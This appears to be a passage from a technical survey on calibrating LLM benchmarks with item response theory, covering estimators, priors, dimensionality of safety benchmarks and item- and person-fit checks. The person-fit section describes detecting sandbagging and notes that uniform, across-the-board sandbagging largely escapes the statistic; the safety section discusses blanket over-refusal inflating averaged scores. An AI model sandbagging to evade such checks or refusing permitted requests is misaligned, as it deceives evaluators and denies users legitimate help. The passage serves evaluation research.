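The method can fail on large benchmarks. Qu and colleagues ran mirt, a widely used R package, on six benchmarks from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, with 2,211 models each. It converged on the two shortest, with 541 and 756 items, and failed on the other four, which had between 1,192 and 12,032. They attribute the failures to items that nearly all models pass or fail, and to pairs of items with almost identical answers. Their set-up had a prior for ability but apparently none for the item parameters,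 and adding priors for those might have prevented some of the failures. A typical grid of ability values can also be too coarse for long tests. Twelve thousand items can locate a model's ability to within a few hundredths of a unit, but the grid points are about 0.2 apart, so nearly all the probability for that model's ability falls on one point.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

A Bayesian calibration starts with a prior distribution for every unknown, including the item parameters. Combining the priors with the likelihood gives a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible different values are given the table of responses. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws thousands of sets of abilities and item parameters from this posterior. If 95% of the draws for an item's difficulty lie between 0.8 and 1.6, that range is a 95% interval. Unlike an interval computed from a standard error,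 it can be lopsided around the estimate, as it should be for an item that only one model solved.

MCMC also lets a risk analyst carry uncertainty into a harm parameter without further formulas, by calculating the parameter once for every draw and looking at the spread of the results. The main drawback is computing time. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses MCMC on success rates from up to 32 attempts by each model on each item, with models chosen to cover a wide range of capability.

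*The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge in different languages, compares maximum likelihood with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a common form of MCMC. Maximum likelihood predicted held-out answers as well or slightly better, with far less computation. The study suggests that the sampler worked poorly with so many unknowns. This is a fair reason to use maximum likelihood for ranking models. It matters less for estimating harm, because the main reason to use MCMC there is to get uncertainty intervals, and the study compared the methods' predictions, not their intervals.

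### Variational inference

Variational inference approximates the posterior instead of sampling from it. The analyst picks a simple family of distributions, typically an independent normal distribution for each parameter, and the software adjusts the means and widths to match the posterior as closely as possible. The software can process the table in small batches, which makes very large tables manageable.

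*A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a typical setup in which abilities and item parameters have normal priors, and the means and spreads of those priors have priors of their own. The response data therefore help determine how strongly an unusual item's estimates are pulled towards those of the other items. The study then uses only the mean of each posterior as a point estimate, so its later analysis does not account for the uncertainty in these estimates.

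The standard errors of item parameters are often too small because the usual approximation ignores correlations between the parameters. For an item with discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 2, in a population of models with standard normal abilities, the errors in a and b have a correlation of about −0.85, because an item that few models solve could be very hard with a gentle curve or somewhat less hard with a steep one. An approximation with independent normal distributions then gives a standard error about half as large as it should be.

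Qu and colleagues found that py-irt, a Python package that uses variational inference, was slower than the other methods they tried and much less accurate on simulated data. They used its default settings except that they limited the number of passes through the data, so the result may not hold with careful tuning. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* uses py-irt for its 1PL model and a different estimator for its 2PL and 3PL models, so any difference in fit between the 1PL and the other two could come from the software.

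### PSN-IRT, a neural estimator

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a neural estimator called PSN-IRT. One small network takes the identity of a language model and outputs its ability. A second takes the identity of an item and outputs its discrimination a, difficulty b, guessing floor c and a ceiling on the chance of success. The four-parameter logistic formula (4PL) combines the ability and the item parameters into a probability of a correct answer, and training adjusts both networks to make the observed answers as likely as possible. Neither network receives the question's text, so an analyst who adds items has to retrain them. The method does not assume normally distributed abilities, and it reports single values without standard errors.

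The data came from 12 language models, eight strong and four deliberately weak, on 11 benchmarks with 41,871 items. PSN-IRT predicted 80.0% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 70.7% to 72.1% for the same 4PL formula fitted by maximum likelihood, MCMC or two kinds of variational inference. Because the formula was the same, the advantage must come from the fitting. An earlier neural method with only one parameter per item reached 79.7%, which suggests that the extra item parameters contributed little to accuracy.

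Zhou and colleagues also split the held-out data in two, ranked the twelve models on each half and compared the rankings. PSN-IRT scored a perfect 1 on their measure of agreement. Maximum likelihood and MCMC each scored 0.97, which means the two rankings differed on only one of the 66 pairs of models.

Twelve models are very few for this many items. Twelve right-or-wrong answers per item allow only 4,096 patterns, so most of the 41,871 items must share a pattern with others. The data can't distinguish items with the same pattern, so any difference between their estimated parameters comes from the training process. Zhou and colleagues checked stability by retraining on random subsets of the items. The resulting discriminations correlated with those from the full set at 0.82 for subsets with 30% of the items, 0.78 for 50% and 0.74 for 70%. One would expect agreement to rise with more shared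 data, so the decline probably reflects variation between training runs. All these runs used the same 12 models, so the check doesn't measure how the item parameters would change with 12 different ones.

### Majorization-minimization

The method that Qu and colleagues published in May 2026 returns to joint maximum likelihood but makes it much faster. It replaces the difficult likelihood with a sequence of ordinary least-squares problems. In each round, the algorithm computes the current exponent aθ + d for every cell and moves it towards the observed answer:

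target = current exponent + 4 × (x − P)

A cell with an exponent of 0 gets a target of 2 if the model passed. A cell with an exponent of 2.25, where P is about 0.90, gets a target of about −1.4 if the model failed. The algorithm then updates the discriminations, the intercepts and the abilities in turn, each time minimising the squared distance from the targets. The factor of 4 ensures that this simpler problem never overstates the improvement in the likelihood, so no round can make the likelihood worse.

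This method was 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest competitor on the six leaderboard benchmarks, and about as accurate as the better alternatives in simulations. In those simulations, the researchers either set an item's discrimination to zero or drew it from a narrow range, between 0.5 and 1, so they are an easy test for a method that must handle very steep items. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems that 140 models attempted, the median estimated difficulty generally rose with the difficulty level people had assigned, though not in every subject.

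The method does not assume a distribution of abilities or produce standard errors. Qu and colleagues list error bounds as future work. Their proof that the algorithm converges assumes that the estimates remain bounded, which may not hold for a small table.

| Method | Treatment of ability | Main cost | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal maximum likelihood | Averages over an assumed distribution, usually normal | Can fail with thousands of items | Standard errors, or a bootstrap |
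| MCMC | Prior, then draws from the posterior | Much more computing time | Intervals for every quantity |
| Variational inference | Prior, then a simple approximation | Needs tuning | Intervals, often too narrow |
| PSN-IRT | One value per model from a neural network | Retraining for new items | None |
| Majorization-minimization | One free value per model | Little computing time | None so far |

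For a harm estimate, marginal maximum likelihood with priors is a sensible default, and MCMC is worth the computation when the table is small enough. The two fastest methods can provide starting values or a quick check on a large table, but the uncertainty still has to be calculated separately.

### Why small sets of models break the fit

The three models in the earlier example have abilities −1, 0.5 and 2, and only the weakest failed the item. With b = −0.25, the likelihood is 0.55 at a = 1.5, 0.95 at a = 5 and practically 1 at a = 20. A steeper curve always fits better, because every model below the difficulty failed and every model above it passed. The estimate of a therefore grows without limit, and the software stops only when it reaches its maximum number of iterations.

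Such perfect splits are common when few models are tested. Suppose that 12 models have abilities spaced evenly from −2.75 to 2.75, and that an ordinary item has a = 1.5 and b = 0. The models will split perfectly on this item about 34% of the time. With 100 models over the same range, this would almost never happen.

Gaps in ability between models cause a related problem. If eight models have abilities near 2 and four have abilities near −2, an item that all the strong ones pass and all the weak ones fail could have its difficulty almost anywhere in between. The table therefore contains no evidence of whether a later model at θ = 0 would be very likely or very unlikely to pass it.

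Overestimated discriminations do the most damage when someone uses them to select or weight items. An item's information about ability is a² × P × (1 − P), so doubling the discrimination a quadruples the information at the item's difficulty and makes the resulting ability estimate look twice as precise as it is.

### Priors and the split-half test

A prior on discrimination prevents the runaway estimate by making extreme values improbable before the analyst sees any answers. Suppose the prior for a is log-normal (the logarithm of a follows a normal curve), with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. For the three models above, with b held at −0.25, the most probable value of a is then about 0.9 instead of infinity. This estimate comes mostly from the prior, since three answers provide little information about the steepness of a curve. With more models, the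 same prior has less influence.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a log-normal prior for discrimination and a normal prior for the intercept. To test the effect of these priors, they randomly split their language models into two halves and calibrated the items separately on each half. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the second, averaging over 10 random splits.

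| Benchmark of harmful requests | Discrimination retained without priors | With priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without priors, the estimated discrimination of the 25 steepest of AdvBench's 520 items fell by nearly three-quarters when it was estimated again on the second half of the models. Choosing the highest estimates favours items that were overestimated by chance, so their estimates tend to fall when different models are used. If the second estimate is right, the first overstated the information from these items by a factor of about 13. With priors, the factor is still about 2.

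However, part of the improvement is automatic, because a prior pulls the estimates from both halves towards the same middle value, making them agree more even if the data are no more consistent. An extremely strong prior would give every item the same discrimination and achieve 100% retention whatever the data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the discriminations unchanged, which suggests the priors were not that strong. An analyst choosing the strength of a prior should also check how well the calibration predicts the answers of models left out of it.

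A log-normal prior rules out negative discriminations, as does the constraint of Qu and colleagues. Because a negative discrimination can indicate a wrong answer key, the search for wrong keys has to come before either restriction is applied, or use a normal prior, which allows negative values.

### How many models a calibration needs

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) investigated these problems on a much larger scale. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language model benchmarks and simulated response tables under three common IRT models. They then estimated the parameters from these tables using marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and a neural estimator of the same type as PSN-IRT. Because they knew the true values in the simulation, they could check the estimated item parameters,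 model rankings and predicted performance against them across 18,000 conditions.

Classical estimators could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. Scalable estimators ran but could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few language models or their abilities were not normally distributed. Both conditions are common in AI evaluation, where abilities often form clusters. These failures arose even though the answers were simulated from IRT models and therefore obeyed their formulas. Real answers are also affected by memorised items, shared prompts and other departures from the formulas, which can add to the error.

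The number of models needed depends on which item parameter is being estimated and how precise the estimate must be. The standard errors below are approximations from a standard large-sample formula for an item with discrimination a = 1. They assume that the models are independent and that their abilities are already known and follow a standard normal distribution.

| Independent models | b, average item (b = 0) | a, average item | b, hard item (b = 2) | a, hard item |
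|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 170 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

With 12 models, the formula is only a crude guide, and the real errors may be worse. Even with 170, the difficulty of a hard item has a standard error of almost half a unit, because few models are able enough to show where its curve rises. Reducing that error to 0.2 would take about 800 models. Hard items will matter most for measuring next year's models, so a risk analyst should check their standard errors rather than the benchmark's average standard error. The table assumes the models are independent, so a calibration that includes many related models needs more models in total.

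Simulations by Qu and colleagues confirmed that adding items does not solve this problem. For a hacking benchmark that only 20 systems have attempted, informative priors are the practical alternative. For example, the time that human experts needed for each task could supply a prior for its difficulty.

An analyst can apply the approach of Jiang and colleagues to a single table by treating the fitted abilities and item parameters as true, simulating a few hundred tables of the same size with the same missing entries, and calibrating each one by the same method. If the difficulties estimated from the simulated tables have errors of 0.8, the original estimates are probably no more accurate.

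### Choosing between the one-, two- and three-parameter models

A more flexible model always fits the table at least as well, provided that the software finds the best fit. The question is whether the improvement is larger than the additional parameters would achieve by fitting noise. Two common criteria add a penalty for each of the k parameters:

AIC = 2k − 2 log L

BIC = k log n − 2 log L

Lower values of AIC and BIC are better. In BIC, n is normally the number of test-takers when the model is fitted by marginal maximum likelihood. With about 170 language models, log n is 5.1, so BIC penalises each parameter about two and a half times as heavily as AIC.

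Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the 1PL and 2PL models on each of their eight safety benchmarks. The 2PL has one more parameter per item, the discrimination, so the published AIC differences show how much 2 log L rose for each parameter added.

| Benchmark | Items | AIC of 1PL minus 2PL | BIC of 1PL minus 2PL | Rise in 2 log L per added discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | +1,005 | −632 | 3.9 |
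| HarmBench | 296 | +615 | −304 | 4.1 |
| SORRY-Bench | 438 | +1,088 | −280 | 4.5 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 802 | +903 | −1,560 | 3.1 |
| AHB | 676 | +578 | −1,539 | 2.9 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,318 | +787 | −3,319 | 2.6 |
| Health-ORSC | 200 | +748 | +125 | 5.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | +460 | −2,089 | 2.6 |

If all items had the same discrimination, chance alone would raise 2 log L by about 1 on average for each added parameter. The actual gains are between 2.6 and 5.7 per parameter. Over hundreds of items, this is strong evidence that discriminations differ, and a likelihood-ratio test rejects the 1PL on every benchmark. The 2PL has the better AIC on every benchmark because each gain exceeds AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter, but it has the better BIC only on Health-ORSC, where the gain exceeds BIC's penalty of 5.1.

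Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose the 2PL and attribute the BIC results to that criterion's heavy penalty. They note that the fitted discriminations vary roughly tenfold within each benchmark. But their own split-half test shows that noise widens this spread, so it is weaker evidence for the 2PL than it appears. The BIC results are a useful warning that 170 models are too few to estimate most discriminations well individually. A 2PL with priors is a reasonable compromise between the two criteria. It allows discriminations to differ where the evidence is strong and pulls the rest toward a common value, and it approaches the 1PL as the prior gets tighter.

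The 3PL's guessing parameter improved AIC on only one benchmark, HarmBench. The researchers suggest that a lenient judge may sometimes accept a bad answer, which would act like a floor on the chance of success. The 4PL never had the best AIC, and neither the 3PL nor the 4PL had a lower BIC than the 2PL on any benchmark.

These results don't compare the 2PL and the 3PL cleanly, because the software didn't reach the 3PL's maximum likelihood. On AdvBench, the 3PL's AIC was 1,132 higher than the 2PL's, but the penalty for its 520 guessing parameters is only 1,040, so the 3PL must have fitted worse. The same happened on OR-Bench-Hard. A 3PL at its maximum likelihood can't fit worse than a 2PL, since it becomes a 2PL when every c is zero. The software's default prior on c may have kept it away from zero, or the search may have stopped early. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note the same failure between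 the 4PL and the 3PL. The practical conclusion still holds, because an analyst gains nothing from parameters that the software can't estimate.

Zhou and colleagues nevertheless report that PSN-IRT worked best with the 4PL, using only 12 models. Each item therefore had 12 answers from which to estimate four parameters, or about seven after they set aside data for validation and testing. An IRT model can predict well with so little data because training constrains the parameters, but the individual estimates of c and the ceiling are not very reliable. For multiple-choice questions with four options, fixing c at 0.25 is often better than estimating it, although a language model that can rule out some options will guess correctly more than 25% of the time.

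The choice between the 1PL and the regularised 2PL affects language model rankings most when discriminations vary widely. Across seven benchmarks, Qu and colleagues found that the more the estimated discriminations varied, the less the ranking by ability agreed with the ranking by percent correct. If both give a language model nearly the same position relative to the others, the 1PL is easier to explain and maintain. If the positions differ, the analyst should find out which items cause the difference before using either result.

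## Checking whether one ability scale fits the data

Calibration software produces an ability estimate for every language model even when the assumptions behind the formulas are false. Five checks test those assumptions. The check for the number of abilities comes first because a second ability in the data can also make the later checks fail.

| Check | What the analyst computes | Sign of failure |
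|---|---|---|
| Number of dimensions | How well one, two or more abilities predict the answers | Extra abilities clearly improve predictions for held-out data |
| Leftover dependence | Correlations between items after allowing for ability | Groups of items that still rise and fall together |
| Item fit | The share of models that pass an item at each level of ability | A share that stays flat or falls among strong models |
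| Person fit | How probable a model's answers are at its estimated ability | Failures on easy items alongside successes on hard ones |
| Differential item functioning | An item's difficulty in separate groups, at equal ability | An item that is harder for one group than for another |

### The number of abilities

Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could produce the correlations between benchmarks. With one factor, each benchmark has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor, and the predicted correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 predict a correlation of 0.72. If the observed correlations are far from these products, one factor is not enough. The share of variance that the factor explains is the average of the squared loadings.

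Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability on each of eight safety benchmarks for 192 language models. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. As a cross-check, they fitted IRT models with one to four abilities to the individual answers and measured how well each predicted the answers of language models left out of the fit.

| Number of abilities | Variance explained across benchmarks | Gain in held-out log-likelihood over one fewer |
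|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | – |
| 2 | 69% | 14,718 |
| 3 | 77% | 6,794 |
| 4 | – | 2,286 |

A single factor leaves more than half of the variance unexplained. The usual criteria for choosing the number of factors give different results. The comparative fit index, which should exceed 0.95, was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three. Parallel analysis, which keeps only factors that explain more variance than they would in random data of the same size, kept three in one version and two in another. BIC also selected two. The researchers use three factors but regard only "at least two" as a robust conclusion.

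The three factors are labeled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which reward refusing harmful requests, are at one end of refusal strictness, and OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, is at the other. Refusal strictness is almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but correlates with contextual harm at 0.65.

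### Why a single safety score misleads

Models with high abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to have low abilities on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations of about −0.7. Averaging the three benchmarks therefore combines scores that tend to move in opposite directions. A model that refuses every request would score 100% on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of 67%. It would rank above a model that handles 65% of the requests correctly on each benchmark, even though only the second model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

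Averaging all eight benchmarks doesn't solve the problem, because five of them test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and a developer can raise the average by making a model refuse more requests of every kind. Models with higher ability on AHB also tended to have lower ability on TruthfulQA, which measures truthfulness (the correlation was −0.56).

Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging raises the average correlation among the three refusal benchmarks from −0.18 to 0.78. The resulting average is a coherent measure of refusal strictness, but a high value means that a model refuses a lot, including requests it should answer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting the abilities separately and justifying the weights of any combined score.

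### The dispute over a general factor

Scores on different capability benchmarks nearly always rise together. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in typical human samples. They declined to call it artificial general intelligence because their benchmarks were fairly similar, which may have inflated the figure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks, with every benchmark loading above 0.76.

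Other studies find several factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, identified comprehension, language modelling and reasoning in results from HELM, a collection of tests run by Stanford University. Models with instruction tuning, which is further training on following requests, were better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, a pattern that a single ability could not produce. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, reduced the results of 60 models on 44 tasks to a few factors that resemble distinct skills. Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, assume a few capabilities rather than one, and hypothesise that families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn computing power into those capabilities.

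The percentages in these studies are not directly comparable, because they depend partly on the number of benchmarks. If every pair among K benchmarks has correlation r, the first principal component, which is similar to the general factor, explains (1 + (K − 1)r) / K of the variance. With r = 0.5, that is 63% for four benchmarks and 51% for 44. Burnell and colleagues also warn that the results of any factor analysis depend on which tasks it includes.

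In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) argues that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer describes such results as provisional. With four models and four benchmarks, random scores would on average put more than half the variance on the first component, so the 64% figure is very weak evidence for any conclusion.

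A much larger study suggests that one ability is nearly enough on a broad test of knowledge. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, used the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They gave each model one ability for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and another for all other subjects, and the two correlated at 0.965. Using two abilities instead of one improved the log-likelihood of 703,696 held-out answers by 244, or about 0.0003 per answer. The gain in the safety study was about 0.02 per answer, some 60 times as large, though the comparison is rough because that study held out whole models.

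Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU conflates separable abilities. They have good evidence that the abilities differ, but the practical difference is small for most models. For about 84% of the models, positions on the STEM scale and the scale for the other subjects were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. The exceptions were models tuned for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, which stood 0.88 standard deviations higher on STEM. The paper also reports that the top 50 models by total score include only 78% of the top 50 on STEM, but random groups of subjects of the same size gave much the same result.

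*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) gives a reason to expect one dominant ability: language models all learn by predicting internet text. This argument is weaker for models with a lot of further training on mathematics or programming. One scale seems a fair summary of general capability across a varied set of models, but it is a riskier assumption for a specialised skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities, in a model trained for it.

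### Why correlated scores do not prove a single ability

Even a very strong first factor is a statistical regularity that need not come from one underlying capacity. Krakauer makes this distinction, citing a century-old argument by the psychologist Godfrey Thomson. Suppose there are a thousand small, unrelated skills of equal importance, and each benchmark draws on a random 80% of them. Any two benchmarks will share about 64% of all the skills, so their scores will correlate at about 0.64/0.80, or 0.8, although no general ability exists.

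Benchmark scores also correlate because newer language models tend to be better at everything than older ones, and because developers train on overlapping data and aim at the same benchmarks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the factors extracted from benchmark scores often stand in for model size. In his alternative statistical model, size can influence several capabilities, which then influence the scores. This model fitted results from a public leaderboard better than ordinary factor models did, and removed the dominant factor. A general ability that grows with size could still exist, but scores from models of very different sizes can't establish that it does.

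Benchmark scores correlate less when the models tested are closer in general ability, which matters a great deal for a harm estimate. Suppose a score is the sum of general ability and an unrelated skill specific to the benchmark, with standard deviations of 2 and 1 across all models. Two benchmarks then correlate at 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If general ability has a standard deviation of only 0.5 among this year's strongest models, and the specific skill still has 1, the correlation drops to 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2. A general factor estimated from models of all ages may therefore be little help in predicting which of two new models is better at hacking. The analyst should repeat the dimension check on recent models alone, if there are enough of them.

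### What multidimensional IRT offers

In multidimensional IRT, each item has a separate discrimination for each of a model's abilities. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes an item's discriminations as weights on a model's abilities. With two abilities, the 2PL becomes

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

where d is the intercept. Suppose an item depends mainly on programming (a₁ = 1.5) and slightly on chemistry (a₂ = 0.5), with d = −1. A model with abilities of 2 in programming and 0 in chemistry has an 88% chance of success. If the abilities are the other way round, the chance is 50%.

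In this formula, a high ability can make up for a low one. A model with average programming ability would reach the same 88% if its chemistry ability were 6. Many real tasks don't allow this. For example, someone who can write malware but can't get it onto the target's network can't complete the attack. If the data show that a task needs both abilities, the analyst can use a version of the formula that multiplies the chances of success for each ability.

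In an exploratory fit, any item may depend on any ability. Rotating the axes doesn't change any of the probabilities, so the analyst has to interpret the abilities afterwards. In a confirmatory fit, the analyst decides in advance which items depend on which ability, and can test that decision against the data. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) sets up both kinds of fit for HarmBench. Its confirmatory fits include one with three abilities based on how language models respond and another with seven based on the subjects of the requests. The paper notes that even if extra dimensions improve predictions, the improvement doesn't show what those dimensions are.

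Estimating more abilities also requires more models. In the safety study, the exploratory fits used up to about 25,000 parameters for 134 models. *Beyond Scores* (2026) goes much further, estimating 35 mathematical abilities for each of 41 models using a table of which abilities each question requires. With so few models, a correlation between two of these abilities has a standard error of up to about 0.16, so the results can hardly show whether the 35 abilities are distinct.

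A simpler option is to calibrate each benchmark separately and look at the correlations between the resulting abilities. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a multidimensional model in which every item depends only on its own benchmark's ability. The risk analyst then has several numbers instead of one, but they are easy to name.

### Leftover dependence between items

Most calibrations assume local independence without testing it. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), for example, states the assumption and then fits the 2PL. A standard test is to calculate the residual x − P for every cell of the response table, where x is the answer (1 or 0) and P is the fitted chance of success, and then correlate the residuals for each pair of items across models. If ability explains everything the items have in common, these correlations should be close to zero.

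For N independent models, chance gives the residual correlations a standard deviation of about 1/√N, or 0.1 for 100 models. A test of 100 items has 4,950 pairs, so more than 200 will lie beyond ±0.2 even if one ability scale fits the data. The analyst should compare the results with tables simulated from the fitted model and look for groups of related items, such as questions on one passage, instead of relying on single pairs.

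The latent space item response model (LSIRM) is a way to find such groups without knowing in advance what the items share. It places models and items as points on a map and adjusts the log-odds of success, the exponent in the IRT formulas:

log-odds = θ + e − distance between the model and the item

Here e is the item's easiness. A model is more likely to solve items that lie near it than we would predict from its ability alone, and items that lie close together are easier for the same models.

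In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied LSIRM to the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. In many tasks, items with the same correct answer grouped together. In a navigation task, for example, the 145 questions with the answer "No" lay in one place and the 105 with the answer "Yes" in another. On a scale where 0 means no more grouping than chance and 1 means perfect grouping, yes-or-no items scored 0.96 and lettered multiple-choice items scored 0.37.

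In the raw records for a task about who is lying, one model got all 122 "Yes" questions right and all 128 "No" questions wrong, as it would by answering "Yes" every time. Another got every "No" question right and every "Yes" question wrong. They scored 49% and 51%, so ordinary IRT would give them similar, middling abilities on this task, although neither result is evidence of reasoning.

Luo and colleagues then added a term for each model's tendency to do better on items with particular answers. One of their examples compares a small model from Microsoft's Phi series with a much larger DeepSeek model. Their totals differ by only 14 correct answers, but on 2,158 items one is right and the other wrong. When the estimated answer tendency was excluded and all other estimates were held fixed, the Phi model fell from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. The median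 model moved 61 places.

The adjusted ranking may not be more accurate. In a separate experiment with 18 models and 2,399 items, scoring answers by the probabilities of option labels, such as A or B, produced more grouping than scoring them by the probabilities of the full option texts under the same prompt. But adding label effects to the statistical model reduced the correlation with the text-based ranking from 0.98 to 0.90. Changing the scoring method is therefore safer than trying to subtract its effects afterwards. For a harm estimate, it is usually best to score the answers a model writes, since an attacker would use those.

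### Item fit and wrong answer keys

To check an item, the analyst sorts the models into bands of similar ability and compares the share that passed in each band with the share the fitted curve predicts. If the curve predicts 70% for a band of 100 models and only 45% passed, the gap is more than five standard errors. A pass rate that drops among the strongest models is a sign of a wrong answer key, as is negative discrimination.

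Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this to search for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks with 20,986 items. They tested 114 models released between 2023 and 2026, and left out models whose answers were too similar to other models' answers. They first estimated abilities from items that agreed with the overall ranking. Then, with the abilities fixed, they fitted two 4PL curves to each item. One curve's ceiling on the chance of success was set to 1, so the chance could rise with ability as usual. The other's ceiling was set to 0, so the chance could only fall with ability. They treated an item as suspicious if the falling curve fitted better.

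Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those with no clear right answer, 95% had a wrong answer key. Of all 874 items where the falling curve fitted better, 81% were wrong or debatable, compared with 3% of the other items. Some errors came from automatic labelling rules, such as one that marked a response as better because it met a formatting requirement. Others came from older datasets that benchmark writers had copied without checking.

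The main weakness of this result is that human experts did not confirm the 95% rate. GPT-5.4 decided which answer keys were wrong by combining the judgements of several strong language models. The search also looks for items on which strong models reject the key, so the two methods would agree even where strong models share a mistake. Land and Bikel did inspect some flagged items by hand and found plainly wrong answers. Counting how many of the ten best models disagree with the key was nearly as accurate, at 91.5%.

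Wrong answer keys are a particular problem for risk work because they make questions look hard. Paquin and Jain matched 5,984 MMLU items to an earlier re-annotation, which had found errors in 6.25% of them. The faulty items had an average difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the rest. An analyst who selects the hardest items to measure the strongest models will also select many faulty ones, so they should have people check the answers first.

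### Person fit

Person fit asks whether a language model's pattern of successes is plausible at its estimated ability. The usual statistic, written l_z, is based on l, the log-likelihood of the model's answers:

l_z = (l − expected value of l) / standard deviation of l

Suppose a model has success chances of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 on four items. If it passes the two easy items and fails the two hard ones, l_z is 0.9, which is unremarkable. If it fails the easy ones and passes the hard ones, its total is the same but l_z is −4.8. In the second case, the model may have memorised the hard items or failed the easy ones on purpose, or the scoring may be wrong.

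Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used l_z to look for sandbagging, in which a model behaves differently because someone is testing it. They instructed models to be extremely cautious on either all or some of the items in HarmBench. They set the threshold so that the test would flag 10% of unaltered models. Depending on the instructions, it caught between 80% and 100% of the models that were cautious on only some items, but it caught only 35% of those that were cautious on every item. A model that refuses more often on every item looks like an ordinary model with a higher ability on this scale, so its response pattern is not improbable. Comparing each model's ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of these models.

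The detection rates are imprecise because each combination of instructions had only about ten runs. A single flag is also weak evidence because of the false-alarm rate. If 20 of 1,000 models were sandbagging selectively and the test caught 90% of them, it would flag those 18 along with 98 models that were not. The test is therefore useful for choosing models to examine more closely. It has not been shown to work against a model trained to evade it, since all the sandbagging in the study came from prompts.

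Mislabelled items can also reveal an implausible pattern, because a model that often agrees with wrong keys has probably learned them. On items that Land and Bikel's method flagged, one high-scoring reward model (a model that rates other models' responses) agreed with the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. The model may have seen the benchmark's data during training, or its developer may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but the answers alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

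### Differential item functioning

An item shows differential item functioning when two groups with the same ability have different chances of passing it. The Mantel–Haenszel test can detect this by sorting models into bands of ability and comparing the groups' odds of success within each band. Suppose that in one band, 60 of 80 models from family A pass an item (odds of 3 to 1) and 20 of 40 models from family B pass it (odds of 1 to 1), so the odds ratio is 3. If the other bands give similar ratios, the item favours family A for a reason other than ability.

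Paquin and Jain ran this test on MMLU, with models derived from Meta's Llama as the reference group. They found moderate or large differences on 43% of items for the Mixtral family, 45% for Solar and 30% for Yi. These percentages call for caution because the test treats related models as separate evidence, and the study's 1,000 models cover 50 combinations of base family and size.

Groups can also be generations of models. When Paquin and Jain calibrated MMLU separately on 99 early models and 606 recent ones, the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.83. If they had differed only by estimation error, the correlation would have been about 0.97, so some items became easier or harder relative to the others. This drift is a problem for any comparison of old and new models that relies on items keeping the same difficulty.

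*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* applies the same idea to its translated mathematics and general-knowledge questions, using answers from about 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The groups here are language versions of an item, all answered by the same models. To place each pair of languages on one scale, the researchers used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank changed least between languages. They then tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier than its English version, after allowing for the language's overall difficulty.

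| Benchmark | Items that differ significantly from English | Average shift in difficulty | Highest rate in any language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 48.3% | 1.14 | 63% (Swahili and Telugu) |
| General knowledge | 31.8% | 1.50 | 69% (Swahili) |

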